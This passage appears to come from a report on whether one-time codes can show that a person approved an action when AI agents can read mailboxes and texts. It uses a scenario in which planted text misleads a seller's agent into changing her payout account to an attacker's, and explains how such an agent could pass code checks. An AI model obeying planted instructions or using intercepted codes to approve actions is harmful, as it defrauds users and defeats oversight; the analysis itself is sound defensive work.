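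Agent makers have commercial reasons to relax code filters, because a company whose growth is slowing will be tempted to remove whatever makes its agent stop and ask the user. 字母榜 cites a survey of Muse users in the United States and Canada by the research firm First Page Sage. An average of 43.8% of all accounts used Muse each day in the week after launch, compared with 24.5% in the week of 25 October. The number of daily users was still growing in early October, but more slowly than in late September. Interest in a new product usually falls after the first week, and these figures are no evidence that the code filter drove anyone away.

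A filter can leave a determined user worse off. If Muse can't find a code through the connector, the user may log in to webmail in Muse's browser, which gives the agent access to the unfiltered mailbox.

Still, the objection is weaker against some measures than others. Forwarding messages by hand and typing codes take effort every day, and people will probably tire of both. Moving codes to a phone takes effort only once. A filter that is on by default takes no effort, and it protects the many users who connected a mailbox for other reasons and never thought about codes.

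Users can also choose separately for each account. Someone who lets her agent enter codes for a newspaper and a restaurant can keep the codes for her bank, her main mailbox and her password manager on her phone. She then has to step in only when the agent needs one of those three.

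## Whether a typed code can show that a person was there

The marketplace can't tell from the six digits it receives whether the seller has moved her codes to a phone that her agent can't read. How useful the digits are as evidence depends on what the marketplace wanted to find out.

### Four things a service may want to know

A service that asks for a code may want to establish any of four things:

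- that the right account holder is behind the request;
- that whoever made the request controls a certain channel, such as a mailbox or a phone number;
- that a person is present and taking part;
- that this person agrees to this particular action.

Control of the channel, identity, presence and consent can each exist without the others. A housemate who reads a seller's texts controls the channel but isn't the account holder. A site selling concert tickets may require a person at the keyboard, to keep out resellers' software, without needing to know who it is. A seller who tells her agent on Monday to switch her payouts on Friday has agreed to the change, but she may be asleep when it happens.

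NIST's *Glossary* defines authentication intent as requiring the user to take some action to confirm that she means to log in. The purpose is to stop malware on her computer from logging in without her knowledge. According to the glossary, one-time codes establish intent by the way they work, and NIST gives typing in a code as an example. That was reasonable when a code on a separate device could reach the web page only if a person typed it, but it no longer holds if an agent can read the code and type it.

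W3C's *Web Authentication*, the standard behind passkeys, distinguishes between user presence, user verification and user consent. Passkeys are cryptographic keys that a phone, laptop or security key uses to log its owner in. The current version of the standard dates from 25 August 2026, according to PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains*. A test of "user presence" establishes only that somebody interacted with the device, typically by touching it. "User verification", for example with a fingerprint or a PIN, is meant to tell one user from another, though it can't distinguish between two people who share a PIN. "User consent" means that the user has read and understood the prompt and agrees to what it asks.

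No sensor can detect understanding, so a service has only indirect evidence that someone agreed. At best, it can establish that it showed the right person the right words and that she then pressed the button.

### What each kind of code shows

Suppose planted text leads the seller's agent to request that the payout account be changed to the attacker's. The marketplace asks for a code and receives the correct one.

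| What the marketplace wants to know | Emailed code | Texted code | Authenticator code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this the right account holder? | Only if nobody and nothing else can read her mailbox | Only if nobody and nothing else can read her texts | Only if nobody and nothing else has the seed or can see the app |
| Does the requester control the channel? | Yes, the mailbox | Yes, the texts sent to her number, but not necessarily her phone | There is no channel, but the requester has access to the seed or the app's screen |
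| Is a person present? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Does she agree to this change? | Unknown, even if the email describes the change, because she may not have read it | Unknown, for the same reason | Unknown, and the app can't describe the change |

Authenticator codes are the worst of the three at showing agreement, though security advice usually ranks them above texted codes. An email or a text can include a sentence about the new bank account. The authenticator app receives nothing from the marketplace after setup, so it shows the same code, 287082, whether the seller is logging in, changing her payouts or closing her account.

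A typed code doesn't show that a person was there, because codes are easy to copy and anyone or anything can type them. An agent with the code in its context can use it as well as a person reading it from a phone. A service could study the rhythm of the keystrokes, but phones fill in codes automatically for people, so a code that appears all at once doesn't show whether a person or an agent entered it.

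A bare code also doesn't show what action it will approve. If the agent tells the seller that it needs a code to look up her sales, and she gets a text reading "Your code is 604913", nothing in the text would make her suspect that the agent has opened the payout form. NIST notes that fake sites can pass codes on to real ones because typing a code doesn't tie it to a particular session.

### Codes that arrive with the amount and the payee

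Some payment codes come with a description of the action they approve. Under the EU's dynamic-linking rule, a bank must tell the customer the amount and the payee. The European Banking Authority's *Usage of SMS for dynamic linking* notes that a text with a one-time code may or may not include these details. If it does, the bank must protect them from tampering. The Authority also says that the payer's own device doesn't have to compute the code. A bank can therefore apparently show the details on the payment page, where the agent is working, and text the customer only the code.

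When the text does include the payment details, the bank infers from the returned code that the customer received the message, read it and submitted the code, and therefore meant to confirm the payment (Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, 2010, *Display Security for Online Transactions*). If an agent reads her texts, the code can come back without her having seen the message.

People who do see the message may not check it. Alzomai and colleagues report an experiment with simulated attacks, apparently the one in AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues (2008), *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization*. In it, 21% of attacks succeeded when half the digits of the payee's account number were wrong, and 61% succeeded when only one digit in eight was wrong. International account numbers are longer, so they are harder to check. The researchers argued that banks can't reasonably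 hold customers responsible for every payment confirmed with a code if many customers can't do the checking.

In one proposal, the customer photographs the payment page on her computer, and software on her phone compares the account number in the photo with the one in the text message. In a trial with a phone of the time, the software could read 49 of 60 photos.

This would catch malware that changes the account number after the customer has typed it. It wouldn't catch a misled agent, because the agent enters the attacker's number itself, so the page and the text message match. An agent that checked the message could compare digits more reliably than a person, but it would compare them with the number from the planted text and find no mismatch.

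A person who delegates the payment may also have nothing to compare the text with. A seller who left the details to her agent may never have seen the right account number, which she would know if she had just copied it from an invoice herself. A message with the account holder's name, or a warning that the account is new, would probably help her more.

### When the user's own computer is compromised

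Researchers studied this problem in a general form long before people used agents. Basin, Radomirović and Schläpfer (2015), in *A Complete Characterization of Secure Human-Server Communication*, worked out when a person can communicate securely with a server through a computer that an attacker controls. Their model has four parties:

- H, the human, who can read, compare and pass on messages and make up random values, but can't do cryptography in her head;
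- P, the computing platform, which the attacker controls;
- S, the server;
- D, a device that the human trusts, which could be a card reader, a phone or even a sheet of paper with codes on it.

Arrows between the parties show who can send messages to whom. H and S have no direct link. The attacker can read, change and invent messages on any link to or from P, but he can't read or change anything on the links among H, D and S.

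The question is which channels the parties can build from these links. A channel is confidential if the attacker can't learn the message, authentic if S accepts a message as coming from H only when H communicated it, and secure if it is both. Authenticity matters most for the payout account, because it does little harm if the attacker learns the seller's new account number, as long as he can't make the marketplace believe that she chose his account.

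#### Without a trusted device

If H has no link to D and shares no secret with S, no protocol can provide a confidential or an authentic channel between H and S, in either direction. Everything H sends or receives passes through P, which can impersonate each to the other without being detected. The proof covers every possible protocol, so adding a second code or rewording the question on the same screen can't solve the problem.

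Secrets that H and S shared beforehand are an exception. Suppose the seller and the marketplace agreed by post that the word "heron" would mean "pay into the account ending 0412". When she types "heron", the computer can pass it on or block it, but can't turn it into a different instruction. The word is good for only one use because the computer has then seen it, which is also why an ordinary password fails. Basin and colleagues consider such protocols of marginal practical interest.

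#### With a trusted device

A trusted device makes an authentic channel possible even for a message that H has just made up. There must be a route from H to S, a link between H and D in at least one direction, an arrow into D and an arrow out of it. In one example, D is a small device with a display that plugs into the computer and shares a secret key with the server. Applied to the payout account, it works like this:

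1. The seller types "pay into the account ending 0412" into the computer.
2. The computer passes the message to the device.
3. The device displays the message, together with a code that it computes from the message and the secret key.
4. The seller checks the message and types the code into the computer.
5. The computer sends the message and the code to the marketplace, which repeats the calculation and compares the results.

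If the computer gives the device the wrong account number, the seller sees that number on the display. If it gives the device the right number and the marketplace a wrong one, the code doesn't match. Although the computer can read everything, it can only block the request.

A typed code can convey a person's agreement even through a compromised computer, but only if the code depends on the message and she sees that message on a device the attacker doesn't control.

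An authenticator app doesn't qualify because it receives no information after setup. The computer can replace 0412 with the attacker's number in everything it sends to the marketplace, and change it back in everything it shows the seller. Neither number reaches the app, so its codes are the same whether or not the computer swaps them.

A device that receives nothing can still confirm a choice from a fixed list. Basin and colleagues give the example of code voting, a method for internet elections. Each voter gets a sheet of paper with a different random code for each candidate and types in the code for the one she wants. The computer can't switch her vote because it doesn't have the other codes. An authenticator app could use the same idea, with one code for logging in and another for changing the payout account. An agent that asked the seller for a login code then couldn't use it to change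 the account. But the code for changing the account still couldn't specify the new one, because nobody could have put that account on the list in advance.

### The agent in place of the compromised computer

To apply the theory to agents, let P be the agent together with the machine it works on. The agent is not an attacker, but the check has to work even when someone misleads the agent. The theory assumes that the attacker controls P completely, whereas planted text often gives only partial or unreliable control. The impossibility result therefore means that the marketplace has no guarantee, though an attack may still fail.

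If the code arrives on the agent's own machine, it goes from S to P and back to S. The seller takes no part and there is no trusted device, so the marketplace can't learn whether she agrees. The same is true when her phone copies a texted code to the agent's Mac, because the agent doesn't need the phone. A permission prompt on the Mac helps only if the agent can't change or click it. The software that displays the prompt would then count as D, even though it runs on the same machine.

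It is better if the code arrives on a separate phone and the seller types it into the agent's machine. The phone can then give the marketplace an authentic channel to the seller, provided that nobody has taken over her phone number. The message must also say what the code is for, because the agent might tell her that it needs a code to log in when it has actually asked the marketplace to send her payouts to an attacker's account.

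| Text on the phone | What the seller can learn | What her typing shows |
|---|---|---|
| "Your code is 604913." | That somebody wants a code | That a person carried the code from the phone to the computer |
| "604913 will send your payouts to a new account ending 7730." | That the agent is not just logging in | That she agreed to the change, if she read the text |

The agent sees the code as soon as the user types it. That does no harm if the marketplace accepts the code only for the change described in the text message.

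In the model, H always compares the messages when the protocol requires it. The experiment with wrong account numbers shows how often real people don't. The marketplace also can't tell whether the phone is separate from the agent's machine, because the digits look the same either way. It can conclude that a person took part only if it has another reason to believe the agent couldn't have read the text.

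### What a replacement check must have

A check that is meant to show a person's agreement must meet three conditions.

To show that a person was there, a check needs an endpoint that the agent can't read or operate. The endpoint is the device, or protected part of a device, on which the person answers. Otherwise, the agent could copy the answer by reading the endpoint or give the answer itself by operating it. A separate phone may not meet this condition, because Apple's iPhone Mirroring lets people use an iPhone from their Mac, and an agent on that Mac might be able to do the same.

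The check also needs a physical act at that endpoint, such as pressing a button, because otherwise software could answer while the person is away. Typing can serve as that act if the person does it at the endpoint. NIST allows the user to transfer a secret between the phone and the computer in either direction. If the marketplace shows a number on its web page and the seller has to type it into an app on her phone, reading her texts doesn't help an agent pass the check, because it would have to operate the phone.

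Finally, the endpoint must display the action, and the answer must be valid for that action only. The display must include whatever an attacker would want to change, here the new account. Otherwise, the seller has to rely on the agent's description of what she is approving.

Even a check that meets all three conditions can't make the seller read what she is approving. NIST no longer accepts a method in which the user compares two numbers and taps "approve", because people may approve without comparing them. Attackers have exploited this by sending repeated requests until the victim approves one to make the requests stop. The marketplace could ask the seller to use her phone to type the last four digits of the new account number, which would at least make her look at it.

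Existing methods meet these conditions to different degrees. A passkey on a separate security key provides the endpoint and the physical act, but such keys usually have no display. A push approval, which the user taps on her phone, meets all three only if the agent can't operate the phone and the request shows the new account. A signing device with its own screen and button can meet all three.

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes a system that would let a service distinguish what an agent did from what a person did. The agent gets its own key, which it can use only within limits that its user has signed. Each request carries one mark showing that the agent is within those limits and another showing whether a human approved this specific action. For risky actions, the system sends a summary to the user's own device, and her approval covers only that action. The marketplace would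 then know that an agent had asked for the change and whether the seller had approved it. Ganesan has not yet built a full version, and the design is mainly for agents that write software.

### The objection that channel control is enough

A login code may not need to show that a person was there. When a shop emails one, it mainly wants to know that whoever is logging in can read mail sent to the address on file. An agent with a mailbox connector can read that mail, so the code is correct to let it through. Most of the sites that Wang and colleagues tested let people reset a password by email alone, so in practice whoever controls the mailbox already controls the account. On this view, codes do what people built them to do, and it is a mistake to fault them for not detecting whether a person is present.

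The objection holds for most logins. A newspaper has little reason to care whether its subscriber or her agent typed the code. Requiring a physical act each time would annoy people and stop agents from working overnight, while adding very little safety.

It is much weaker for step-up checks. The marketplace asks for a code before a payout change because the wrong person may control the session, but anyone who controls it through an agent may be able to read the mailbox too. Services also take codes to mean more than channel control. Banks treat a returned code as the customer's decision to pay, and NIST counts typing one as a sign of intent. A marketplace that only wants to confirm channel control can keep using codes, but it then shouldn't tell a seller whose earnings have disappeared that she approved the payout change.

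A stronger check is also less of a burden for such actions. A seller may log in every day, but she probably changes her payout account only once every few years, and she can spare a minute to confirm the new account on another device.
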